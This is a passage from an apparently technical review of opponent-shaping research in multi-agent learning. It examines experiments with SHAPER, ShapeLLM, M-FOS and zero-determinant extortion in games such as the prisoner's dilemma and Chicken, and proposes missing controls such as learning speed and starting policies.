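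Scores alone can't distinguish a co-player that has learned not to take SHAPER's coins from one that hasn't learned to play. SHAPER averaged 4.63 per episode against a naive learner, which averaged −3.35. They would get these scores if SHAPER took an average of 4.63 coins per episode, including 1.68 of the co-player's colour (each of which loses the co-player two points), and the co-player took none.

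To address this, Khan and colleagues first centred each player's view of the grid on that player, which made it easier for beginners to learn against experts. They then trained new PPO learners against three competent partners: a pretrained PPO learner and two scripted coin collectors. Each new learner ended up collecting about as many coins per episode as its partner. SHAPER's co-players also collected coins competently, so a complete failure to learn does not explain their low scores.

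The researchers also compared SHAPER with two naive partners, one untrained and learning alongside the co-player, and the other pretrained and frozen. They used the Coin Game and a larger grid game called "IPD in the Matrix". In the larger game, players walk around an 8 × 8 grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and each player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating. These are the average scores per episode over 100 seeds, with the co-player's score second.

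| Partner | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Pretrained naive learner | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 |
| Co-trained naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

Partner experience alone does not explain SHAPER's effect on the co-player. In the Coin Game, replacing the co-trained partner with the pretrained naive learner lowered the co-player's average by 0.56, while replacing it with SHAPER lowered it by 3.61. In IPD in the Matrix, the co-player tripled its score beside SHAPER, which is hard to attribute to a partner that prevents learning. The M-FOS result in the Coin Game, where both players gained, is also hard to explain that way.

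The size of the Coin Game effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Khan and colleagues also report medians, and the co-player's median score beside the pretrained partner was 1.48, compared with a mean of −0.30. They give a standard deviation of 0.47 for that mean, but a mean and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation apart. The 0.47 may be a standard error, which would mean that the runs varied far more. The co-player did much worse beside SHAPER by both mean and median, with a median of −1.73.

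When Khan and colleagues extended the Coin Game trials until rewards converged, which took 5,000 episodes, the average reward of SHAPER's co-player fell further, to −4.84. The average rose to 0.26 when the co-player was paired with the pretrained naive learner instead. If SHAPER's co-player had only been held back at the start by facing an expert, it should have recovered at least partly.

However, the pretrained control is limited because it matches SHAPER in having prior experience but not in what it learned from that experience. In IPD in the Matrix, SHAPER collected about 3.5 coins at a time in the first 20 episodes, nearly all that were available, and favored defect coins. This left its co-player with cooperate coins. The co-player got some reward for playing a cooperative mix and learned to collect more cooperate coins. By the end, about 60% of the co-player's coins were cooperate coins,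 compared with about 10% for independent learners. The independent learners collected only about 1.5 coins each, because under mutual defection they gained more by interacting often than by collecting more coins.

A pretrained naive learner is therefore a competent defector, but it may not clear the grid as SHAPER does. Khan and colleagues interpret SHAPER's early collecting as its method of shaping. They may be right, but an agent that simply preferred defect coins and was fast enough to take them all would leave the co-player in the same position. Researchers could test this by pairing two naive learners on a grid with no defect coins for the first 20 episodes. If the co-player kept its preference for cooperate coins after the defect coins returned, scarcity alone would be enough to produce SHAPER's effect.

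An agent trained like SHAPER but rewarded only for the current episode would be a more general control, provided it collected coins as fast as SHAPER.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with language models and examined two of the other possible causes, starting policies and extra observations. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each player receives a prompt describing the payoffs and the last round's moves, and answers with a single letter, such as C or D. It receives a penalty for any other answer.

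ShapeLLM adapts SHAPER to language models, which have no hidden state that carries over between episodes. The shaper's prompt instead includes a running count of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred during the trial. A trial consists of five games played in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates by PPO after every episode to increase its reward in that episode. The shaper updates only after the trial ends, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. Training runs for 200 to 300 epochs, and then each pair that trained together plays 100 games.

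The table gives the average reward per round. The shaper results come from five seeds per game, and the shaper's reward is first.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

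In the last game, the shaper receives 6 for mutual cooperation instead of the usual 3, so it earns more by cooperating than by exploiting its co-player. With this payoff, the shaper got the naive learner to cooperate in every run. In Stag Hunt, both players earned close to the maximum of 4.

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma result is extreme. The game's payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Given these payoffs, the two scores imply that the naive learner cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The naive learner would have gained a point in almost every round by defecting. But on average it defects less than once in the 100 moves it makes between updates, so it gets very little evidence that defecting would raise its score.

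The shaper reached this outcome in stages. It cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, kept it steady for a while, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. This looks like an agent testing how far it can exploit its co-player while keeping the co-player cooperative. Still, the shaper differed from the naive learner it replaced in its observations and learning speed as well as its objective. All five seeds also began with the same language model, so their consistent results don't rule out an effect that depends on how that model plays before training.

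### Starting policies

Starting policies matter most in games with several equilibria, where a small initial lean can decide which one the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the risk depends on the payoffs. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that two identical naive learners can settle into stable exploitation only if

T + S > R + P

T and S are the payoffs of the exploiter and its victim, and R and P are what each player gets from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, T + S and R + P both equal 4, so the model allows only mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The two sums are also equal in LOLA's original experiments. But in Lee and colleagues' tournaments, T is 5 and T + S is larger than R + P, so one player can end up exploiting the other simply because of where the two started.

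The choice of naive learning algorithm can also change the trajectory. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can learn to cooperate when it plays against itself, even if it starts by always defecting. The agent learns Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. A researcher who assumes that any naive pair would defect could therefore wrongly attribute cooperation to a suspected shaper.

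How often a language model initially chooses each action depends on the wording of the prompt, including the letters that stand for the actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to vary the co-player's starting policy. They examined all 325 pairs of capital letters and chose three pairs for each game, aiming for co-players that initially chose the first action 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against all three co-players, none of which earned more than 0.07.

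The co-players' starting points were less varied than these targets suggest. Averaged over the five situations that a naive learner can face, the three co-players initially cooperated 75%, 66% and 33% of the time. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for some co-players, and did not report results for two naive learners playing each other with the same letters. So the experiment is good evidence that ShapeLLM works from several starting points, but it doesn't measure how much of each result came from shaping.

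Changing the prompt in other ways had a larger effect. When the payoffs appeared in a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and its co-player's rose to 0.53. The researchers attribute this to the shaper's own starting policy. When they reversed the order of the actions, both players chose the first action about 99% of the time before training, and in some runs they never tried anything else. The researchers had to add a reward for exploration, after which the shaper scored 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in one of five Chicken runs both players still swerved throughout.

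### Extra observations

A player that sees more of the past can respond to more of it, whether or not it is trying to influence anyone's learning. To test whether this explained their results, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. The extra information made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. But in Chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 and its co-player 1.38. It reached its preferred equilibrium, where it drives straight and the other player swerves, in 80% of runs.

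The 80% came from only five runs, so chance could explain what looks like a naive learner shaping its co-player by accident. If each equilibrium were equally likely, a given player would win at least four of the five runs about 19% of the time. The players also had a lopsided start, since in 40% of the first rounds the better-informed player already drove straight while the other swerved.

Changing the letters that the other player used for its actions reversed the advantage completely. In 46% of first rounds, the better-informed player now swerved while the other player drove straight. The better-informed player earned 1.00 in every run, and the other player earned 3.00. ShapeLLM still won against a co-player that used the same letters.

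| First player in Chicken | Original letters | Co-player's letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with extra observations | 2.60, 1.38 | 1.00, 3.00 |
| ShapeLLM | 2.98, 1.01 | 2.99, 1.01 |

This small table contains some of the best evidence in the study. The outcome between two naive learners depended largely on their starting policies, while ShapeLLM steered its co-player to the intended outcome from both starts. Without the second column, a reader might have concluded that extra observations were enough to shape a co-player.

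The researchers conclude that shaping requires an agent to observe and respond to its co-player's learning across episodes. The control does not support a conclusion this strong, because the naive learner's counts reset to zero in every episode, while the shaper's counts covered the whole trial. To test the shaper's actual observations, researchers would need to give a naive learner the same trial-long counts. They could also train a shaper that sees only the last round to find out whether it needs the counts.

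### Slower updating

The naive learner with extra observations updated after every episode, like other naive learners, while ShapeLLM updates only once per trial. *Leading the Pack* notes that model-free shapers generally update once per trial. Such a shaper therefore also changes slowly, which gives a co-player time to adapt to it between updates.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower responds. Learners that follow simple rules can take on these roles because they update at different speeds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) considers a classifier and the people who adapt their behaviour to get a good result from it. Changing how often each side updates is enough to let either one act as the leader.

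Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) showed the effect in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, using a game where two players choose positions on a circle. Each player wants to be near its own favourite point but far from the other player, and follows its own gradient without trying to influence the other. From two of the starting points, the players reached the same equilibrium whenever their learning rates were equal. When one player had a rate of 0.171 and the other 0.017, the same starting points could lead to a different equilibrium.

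Chasnov and colleagues explain that the fast player stays near its best response while it waits for the slow player to move, so the slow player in a sense leads and has an advantage. Their example supports the claim about leading better than the claim about an advantage, because both players, including the slow one, do worse at the other equilibrium under the game's own cost formula.

Biologists have a clearer account of why being slow can be an advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied species that benefit from each other and argued that a slowly evolving species bargains more effectively because it can't give in quickly, which makes its threats credible. This can happen without any individual or species planning it.

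The same thing can happen in Chicken, as a small calculation with Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs shows. Both players get 2 when they swerve and −5 when they crash, and otherwise the one who drives straight gets 3 and the other 1. Suppose that each player has a single probability of swerving and ignores past rounds. If the other player swerves with probability *p*, swerving more often raises a player's return at the rate

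6 − 7p

Swerving therefore gives a higher expected score unless the other player swerves more than 6/7 of the time, or about 86%. Suppose two naive learners both start with a 50% chance of swerving, one with a step size of 0.02 and the other with 0.002. Both gradients point towards swerving at first. After eight updates, the fast player swerves 89% of the time and the slow one 52%. From then on, the slow player gains by driving straight, while the fast player still gains by swerving. The slow player ends up scoring 3 and the fast one 1, almost exactly the scores of ShapeLLM and its co-player.

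A slow player can also overcome a bad start. If its learning rate is *s* times its co-player's and both begin below 6/7, it ends up driving straight when

6/7 − p_slow > √s · (6/7 − p_fast)

For example, suppose the slow player starts at 50% and its co-player at 10%. If both learned at the same rate, the slow player would end up swerving, but if it learns at a tenth of its co-player's rate, it wins. The language models condition their moves on the previous round, so this calculation can't predict their results, but it does mean that ShapeLLM's success from an unfavourable start doesn't rule out learning speed as the cause.

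In Stag Hunt, one player's slower learning can help both players. With Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so more than half the time. Consider a case where one player starts by hunting stag 60% of the time and the other 30%. If they learn equally fast, the first drops below 50% before the second rises above it, and both end up hunting hare. If the first learns less than a quarter as fast as the second, both end up hunting stag.

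Learning slowly can also be a disadvantage. In the Tandem game, a naive partner that learns at a tenth of the co-player's rate leaves the co-player's number at 0.91 instead of 0.50. The co-player's payoff is then 0.82 and the slow partner's is −0.82, whereas both would get zero at equal rates. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, likewise found that the advantage in their model of cooperating species could shift between the slower and the faster side, depending on how the species rewarded each other, on asymmetries in their payoffs and on how many partners each had.

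*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) notes that learning rates do not affect which points are equilibria. It also proves that when each of two players adjusts a single number, a stable equilibrium stays stable whatever the ratio of their learning rates. This guarantee doesn't extend to players with several parameters, including those using five-number policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Learning rates can still affect which of several stable equilibria the players reach, and in some games they determine whether the players can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

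A slow naive learner also leads in a weaker sense than a player that plans for its follower's response. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the slow player's update includes a term for how the follower's response will change, much as LOLA's does. A naive learner's update has no such term, so it doesn't account for its co-player's adaptation.

### How much could speed explain in ShapeLLM?

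Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a tenth of the naive learner's 1.41 × 10⁻⁶. In Stag Hunt the shaper's rate was about a seventeenth of the naive learner's. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment they also limited how far the shaper's policy could move in one update much more tightly, using a PPO clipping range of 0.0001 for the shaper and 0.2 for the naive learner.

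They reduced the shaper's learning rate and clipping range mainly for stability, because outcomes varied widely between seeds under the default settings. This is a sensible reason, but the consistency of their results therefore depended partly on slowing the shaper down. Their control for extra observations gave both players the naive learner's settings, so it doesn't test whether a slow partner would have had the same effect.

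Learning speed seems most likely to matter in Chicken and Stag Hunt, where the naive pairs already reach more than one equilibrium and a slow partner could change which one they reach. It is a weaker explanation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a slow partner would teach its co-player to cooperate only if its policy already rewarded cooperation strongly enough. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other three, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's rule the partner's probability of cooperating must be higher by at least 1/3 after its co-player cooperates than after its co-player defects. None of the three starting policies that Garcia Segura and colleagues list for naive learners comes close to that. They don't list the shaper's starting policy, which might be different, but a slow learner that started with a policy like these would teach its co-player to defect.

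The results with the reversed prompt also count against speed as the main cause in the prisoner's dilemma. With that prompt, the shaper's learning rate was nearly half the naive learner's instead of a tenth, and the shaper still earned 3.99. If the tenfold difference had been essential, narrowing it should have weakened the effect.

Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations show that slow learners can preserve cooperation in a population without any shaping, but that result doesn't transfer easily to pairs. In populations of only ten learners, often only a small or moderate share of runs ended in cooperation. They also found that random noise in the updates could lead a large population to cooperate even when everyone learned at the same rate, while an isolated pair with the same kind of noise still defected.

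In matching pennies, the shaper instead had the higher learning rate, about 2.4 times the naive learner's in the main experiment and about 45 times in the version with the reversed prompt. Being a slow leader therefore can't explain its near-perfect score there. The shaper may have been a fast follower, since an agent that learns much faster than its opponent can track and exploit that opponent's habits. The shaper does update less often, but the size of its updates may matter more.

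Khan and colleagues' experiments are less exposed to this problem, because neither the trained shaper nor the pretrained naive partner updated its parameters while the co-player adapted. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a frozen naive partner is almost always one that consistently defects, so this baseline shows only what a co-player learns from such a partner. The co-player could learn something quite different from a partner that started with a more cooperative policy and changed it slowly.

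### The missing control

ShapeLLM needs a slow naive learner as a control. It should have the shaper's starting policy, its prompt with the trial-long counts, and its learning rate, clipping range and other training settings. Like the shaper, it should update only at the end of a trial, using the experience from all five episodes. It should differ only in that each move gets credit just for rewards in the same episode. A shaper's move in the first episode gets credit for rewards in all five, including those after the co-player has updated.

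If this learner also led its co-player to hunt stag, or got its preferred outcome in Chicken from both starts, the shaping objective would not be needed to explain those results. If it failed where ShapeLLM succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the objective matters. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several learning rates, since a tenfold difference may have no effect in one game and decide the outcome in another. Training a shaper at the naive learner's full rate would also be a useful check, although the instability that Garcia Segura and colleagues saw may make this difficult.

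| Possible cause | Control | Have researchers run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | An equally skilled partner rewarded only for the current episode | Partly: Khan and colleagues used pretrained naive learners, whose skills differed from SHAPER's |
| Starting policy | Shaper and naive pairs compared from the same several starts | Partly: Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the co-player's start, but compared naive learners from two starts only in Chicken |
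| Extra observations | A naive learner with everything the shaper sees | Partly: Garcia Segura and colleagues provided counts for the current episode only |
| Slower updating | A naive learner with the shaper's learning rate and update schedule | Not in either study; Khan and colleagues' frozen partner covers only the case of no updating |

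## Fixed policies that steer a learner, and tests of responsiveness

A partner with a fixed policy does not adapt to what the learner learns, but it still determines what the learner will learn, because its policy determines which behaviour earns the highest return. With the partner's policy fixed, the learner's return depends only on its own policy, so naive learning becomes an ordinary search for the best reply.

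Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 75% of the time after its co-player cooperates and 25% of the time after its co-player defects. With the payoffs used earlier and no discounting, the co-player gets −1.5 per round whether it always cooperates, always defects, or mixes the two. The difference of one half between the two cooperation rates is exactly Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold, at which the reward for cooperating cancels the payoff lost by cooperating. A naive learner paired with this player has no gradient to follow and keeps its initial policy. It would learn to cooperate if the difference were slightly larger and to defect if it were slightly smaller.

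*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a player can use a fixed policy to hold its co-player's long-run score at any value between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

### Zero-determinant extortion

Press and Dyson also found fixed policies that let the co-player's score vary but tie it to the player's own. These "zero-determinant" policies, named after a determinant that vanishes in the derivation, enforce a linear relation between the two long-run scores whatever the co-player does. In the extortionate version, with mutual defection worth −2, the relation is

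V_X + 2 = χ · (V_Y + 2)

Here X is the extortioner, Y is the co-player, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every point the co-player gains.

To build such a policy, take the extortioner's last move as a starting value, 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Then adjust it by a small multiple of the extortioner's gain minus three times the co-player's gain. With a multiple of 0.1, the policy is:

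| Last round (extortioner, co-player) | Gains over mutual defection | First gain minus 3 × second | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1, 1 | −2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| C, D | −1, 2 | −7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| D, C | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| D, D | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the adjustments must average zero, which makes the extortioner's average gain three times the co-player's.

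With these payoffs, the extortioner ends up cooperating five times for every seven times that the co-player does. If the co-player cooperates in a share *y* of rounds, its score is

V_Y = −2 + (3/7) · y

The co-player does best by always cooperating, which earns it −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1, and the co-player gains a full point by always cooperating with it, instead of 0.43. This gain shrinks as the factor rises, and the incentive to cooperate approaches zero as the factor grows without limit.

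A learner that adjusts its policy to increase its own payoff therefore has a reason to cooperate more at every stage, even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They simulated learners that could change some parts of their policy more easily than others, and in every case the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 while the learner got 1.59. They had no general proof that a learner could not get stuck before the extortioner reached that maximum.

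Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended an earlier proof by Chen and Zinger to games with discounting. They showed that if a learner facing an extortioner keeps improving its payoff until it can improve no further, it ends up cooperating on the opening move and after every round in which it cooperated, so from then on it always cooperates. Foerster and colleagues' payoffs and discount factor satisfy the theorem's conditions. The extortioner then has to open by defecting and raise its other probabilities slightly, but both players' final scores stay the same.

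A comparison with naive learners would easily show this influence. A naive learner gets −1.98 against another naive learner and would end at −1.57 against the extortioner, a gain of 0.41. LOLA raised the learner's average score by a similar amount, 0.46. An observer who saw only these payoffs could not distinguish an agent that models its co-player's next update from a fixed table of four probabilities.

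The learner accepts the bad terms because it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed. Press and Dyson point out that a player with a "theory of mind" who thinks the extortioner might change its policy could refuse to cooperate and hope for a better offer. But if the extortioner has set its policy and "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers the player's own payoff. Experiments with people partly fit this reasoning. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies, and extortion earned more than generosity when the experiment was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

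Extortion works badly against another extortioner. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak note that if each player's policy guarantees that player twice what the other gets, both get nothing. They also object to the word "evolutionary" in the title of Press and Dyson's paper, because evolution happens in populations and the learner in that paper is an individual that adapts.

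### M-FOS against a co-player that best-responds

Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS can learn something close to extortion by itself. They trained it against a co-player that is given M-FOS's next policy before each episode and takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS averaged a score of −0.71. When they plotted the scores that different co-players would get against its policy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under extortion.

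M-FOS's score of −0.71 is what an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets from a co-player that always cooperates. This may be a coincidence, since Lu and colleagues do not report a factor. The score is also below −0.5, the most that any commitment could earn with these payoffs. The co-player can always secure −2 by defecting, and M-FOS cannot earn more than −0.5 if the co-player gets at least −2.

This experiment largely removes the co-player's learning trajectory. The co-player adapts almost fully to each new policy, so M-FOS has little to gain from preparing it in one episode and exploiting it in the next. That leaves M-FOS with the advantage of moving first. But against an ordinary naive learner, M-FOS got −0.51 and the learner got −2.14, less than the learner would have got by always defecting. A fixed policy could hardly keep a learner cooperating for long at a payoff that low, so against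 this learner M-FOS depended on changing its policy during the trial.

The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn by committing to a strategy when the follower best-responds. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a committed player can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, meaning one that does almost as well over a long game as it would have done with the best single action. In some games, a player who changes strategy over time can earn more than the Stackelberg value against common learning rules. In constant-sum games, or when the learner has only two actions, the player can't earn noticeably more than this value against a no-regret learner. These results concern learners that choose between actions, so they don't transfer directly to learners that adjust whole policies in the prisoner's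 dilemma. The Stackelberg value is still a useful baseline, because commitment against a learner that has already found its best reply can't produce a score well above it.

### M-MAML, which only chooses where to start

M-MAML, which trains only its starting policy and then learns naively, is the hardest to classify. The table gives the naive learner's results against each of three partners in the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation rates calculated from the scores as before.

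| Partner | Partner's score | Naive learner's score | Naive learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | 2% |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | 63% |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | 74% |

M-MAML raised the naive learner's score by 0.70, compared with 0.46 for LOLA. It also changed the learner's behaviour more, even though it lacks the term for influencing its co-player that LOLA includes in every update.

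This can reasonably be called shaping. Training selected the starting policy for its effect over a whole trial in which the co-player learns, and the policies it found, mostly close to tit-for-tat, lead a naive learner to cooperate. If the co-player had been unable to learn, the same objective would have favoured a policy that exploits whatever the co-player already does.

The argument against calling M-MAML a shaper is that nothing it does during the trial depends on the co-player's learning. An ordinary naive learner given M-MAML's starting probabilities would be identical to it from then on, and their co-players would follow the same trajectory. A naive learner might also begin near tit-for-tat by accident. On this view, M-MAML is a naive learner with a favourable start. That start encourages the co-player to cooperate and keeps M-MAML's own updates from leading to defection, because a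 learner has less reason to defect against a partner that cooperates and reciprocates.

The first answer better describes how the policy came about, and the second better describes the agent at play. If "opponent shaping" means choosing behaviour for its effect on how a co-player learns, then the training process did the shaping, and the running agent carries out the behaviour that training selected. No test on the running agent can reveal this, because the naive learner with the same start would get the same result on every test.

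In the other games, the value of a good starting policy depended on the game and the opponent. In matching pennies, M-MAML earned only 0.01 against a naive learner, while M-FOS earned 0.20. A good first policy is of little use there, since an opponent can counter any predictable play. In Chicken, M-MAML earned 0.27 against a naive learner, compared with LOLA's 0.94. But it lost only 0.42 against LOLA, whereas two LOLA agents playing each other lost about 86 each. Lu and colleagues explain that M-MAML can influence LOLA from the first step, before LOLA commits to driving straight. M-MAML was easy to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, where it got −1.86 to M-FOS's −0.67.

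### What memory adds to a fixed policy

Good Shepherd is an explicit attempt to find the best fixed policy for influencing a learner. Balaguer and colleagues tested it in 12 two-player games against simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, constant defection and constant cooperation. It did significantly better than the best alternative in the prisoner's dilemma and as well as the best alternative in the other 11 games. In most of these games, training a fixed policy therefore added little over picking the right simple strategy, although the right strategy could differ from game to game.

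Khan and colleagues compared Good Shepherd with SHAPER, which can remember earlier episodes and change its play during a trial. Each cell gives the agent's score first and its naive co-player's second. Scores are per round for the first two games and per episode for the others.

| Game | Two naive learners | Good Shepherd | SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2.0, −2.0 | −1.0, −1.3 | −0.1, −2.8 |
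| Matching pennies | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| Coin Game | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.44, −4.17 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| IPD in the Matrix | 5.56, 5.56 | 16.16, 24.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |

Judging by the scores in the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in about 90% of rounds with Good Shepherd and nearly all rounds with SHAPER. A fixed policy was thus enough to produce most of the change in the learner's behaviour. The agents differed much more in how often they cooperated themselves, which was about 80% of rounds for Good Shepherd and about 10% for SHAPER. Memory seems to have mattered less for teaching the learner to cooperate than for exploiting it afterwards.

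Matching pennies separates the two agents completely. As in rock-paper-scissors, the best fixed policy is to play at random, so SHAPER had to keep up with the learner's changing policy to score 0.9. This is strong evidence of responsiveness, though an agent that only predicts its opponent could also do well in this game. The learner's −0.9 also shows that it was far from a no-regret learner, because either always heads or always tails would have scored at least zero, whatever the opponent played.

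The Coin Game does not separate them, and Good Shepherd scored slightly higher. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because Good Shepherd's network has no memory and should not be able to punish a player for taking its coins. They found that the current position often reveals the last move. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly just went for the same coin and a new one appeared under them. The only other explanation is that everything started on that square, which happens 0.12% of the time. An agent without memory can therefore respond to past behaviour by looking at the grid. Researchers who remove an agent's memory need to check that the environment doesn't contain the same information.

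In IPD in the Matrix, Good Shepherd raised its co-player's score more than SHAPER did. But when two Good Shepherd agents played each other, both scored 0, while two SHAPER agents scored about 16.5 each. The zero scores fit Sigmund and Nowak's warning about extortioners meeting each other.

### The frozen co-player test

To test whether SHAPER responds to a change in its co-player's learning, Khan and colleagues let a naive learner update for two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma and then stopped its learning for the rest of the trial. SHAPER had not trained against such a co-player. Once the learning stops, the co-player can no longer be shaped, so the best response is to exploit its fixed policy.

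SHAPER averaged −0.8 and its co-player −2.0. An agent without memory across episodes got −1.25, and its co-player −1.75. After the freeze, SHAPER moved to mutual defection if the co-player's policy was uncooperative, and defected against the co-player if that policy was cooperative. The agent without this memory did not adapt.

It is unclear which agent this was. The description of the experiment and the plots name Good Shepherd, while the results text and table call it "SHAPER without context", meaning without memory of earlier episodes. If it was Good Shepherd, the comparison changed the type of network as well as the memory. In a related experiment, where the researchers reset SHAPER's memory between episodes, the text calls this version "SHAPER without context" but the table calls it "SHAPER without history".

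The scores also imply that both agents cooperated in about 40% of rounds, while SHAPER's co-player cooperated in about 80% and the other agent's in about 58%. So SHAPER didn't do better by defecting more often overall. It may have chosen better moments to defect after the freeze, or it may have made its co-player more cooperative during the two episodes before the freeze. To separate these explanations, researchers could save one set of frozen policies and have both agents play against all of them.

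The memory-reset experiment used matching pennies. With episodes of two rounds, SHAPER earned 0.5 with its memory intact and 0.0 when the researchers wiped it after each episode. With episodes of 100 rounds, both versions earned 0.5, because a long episode gives an agent time to work out its co-player's current policy without remembering earlier episodes. Good performance after a memory reset is therefore evidence that an agent ignores its co-player's changes only if the episodes are very short.

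### Replays and changed learning rates

The replay baseline would affect these agents differently. Replaying Good Shepherd's policies reproduces Good Shepherd, so a fresh learner with a different start should face the same partner. A recording of SHAPER or M-FOS would contain changes timed for another learner. If the live agent influences fresh learners in the intended direction more reliably than its recordings do, the difference measures how much responding to the learner helped.

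A successful replay can rule out a need for feedback from the learner, but it can't rule out planning. Deng and colleagues' strategies that beat the Stackelberg value are schedules fixed in advance, which change over time without reacting to the learner. An agent that knows its co-player's learning rule can plan its influence in this way, and a recording of its actions would work just as well on similar learners.

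Such planning can be very hard, however. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal schedule in general-sum games, even with full knowledge of the learner's rule. A shaper may therefore settle for a fixed policy, which is much easier to find.

Changing the co-player's learning rate would give different information. For zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis separate two ways to earn more than the value of the game from a common family of learners. If η is the learner's step size and *T* the number of rounds, the gains scale as

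fixed play: 1/η, and changing play: η · T

A fixed strategy gains while the learner is still giving up bad actions, so it gains for longer against a slower learner. Changing play exploits the learner's delay in responding, and the learner loses more with each delayed step when its steps are large. Within the range where both results hold, doubling the learning rate should roughly halve the gain from a fixed strategy and double the gain from changing play. In matching pennies, neither action is bad against random play, so the gain from a fixed strategy is zero, which agrees with Good Shepherd's score.

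Experiments in *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) found both kinds of gain in a designed game, and the fixed strategy also earned a surplus in a random game with 30 actions per player. Longer trials could also help separate the two kinds of gain. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studied learners with noisy information and falling learning rates. Under those conditions, a fixed strategy gains at most a constant amount however long the game lasts, while alternating play can keep gaining.

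These predictions may not hold in the prisoner's dilemma, where learning speed could have the opposite effect. M-FOS profited from a naive learner's delay there and earned less from the best responder, which had almost no delay. A fixed extortioner should bring slow and fast learners to the same final policy, but it collects more from a fast one along the way.

Changing the co-player's learning rate could also help show whether the agent tracks learning or only the current policy, which the frozen co-player test leaves open. Researchers could run the suspected shaper with a slow learner and a fast one, and compare its behaviour at moments when the two learners have the same policy. If it behaves the same way with both, its response to the current policy is enough to explain its behaviour. If it behaves differently, for example by exploiting the slow learner earlier, it must be using some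 information about how the co-player reached that policy or how fast it is changing. The two learners' recent moves would also have to match, since an agent with a long memory might otherwise respond to old behaviour without tracking learning.

### Why responsiveness is not enough

An ordinary naive learner would pass a simple version of the frozen co-player test. If its co-player stops learning while still cooperative, the naive learner's gradient may lead it to defect, so its behaviour changes after the freeze even though it has no representation of the co-player's learning. Tit-for-tat responds within a single round. Replacing one fixed co-player with another halfway through a trial would be a useful control, because an agent that only responds to policies should adapt to this change too.

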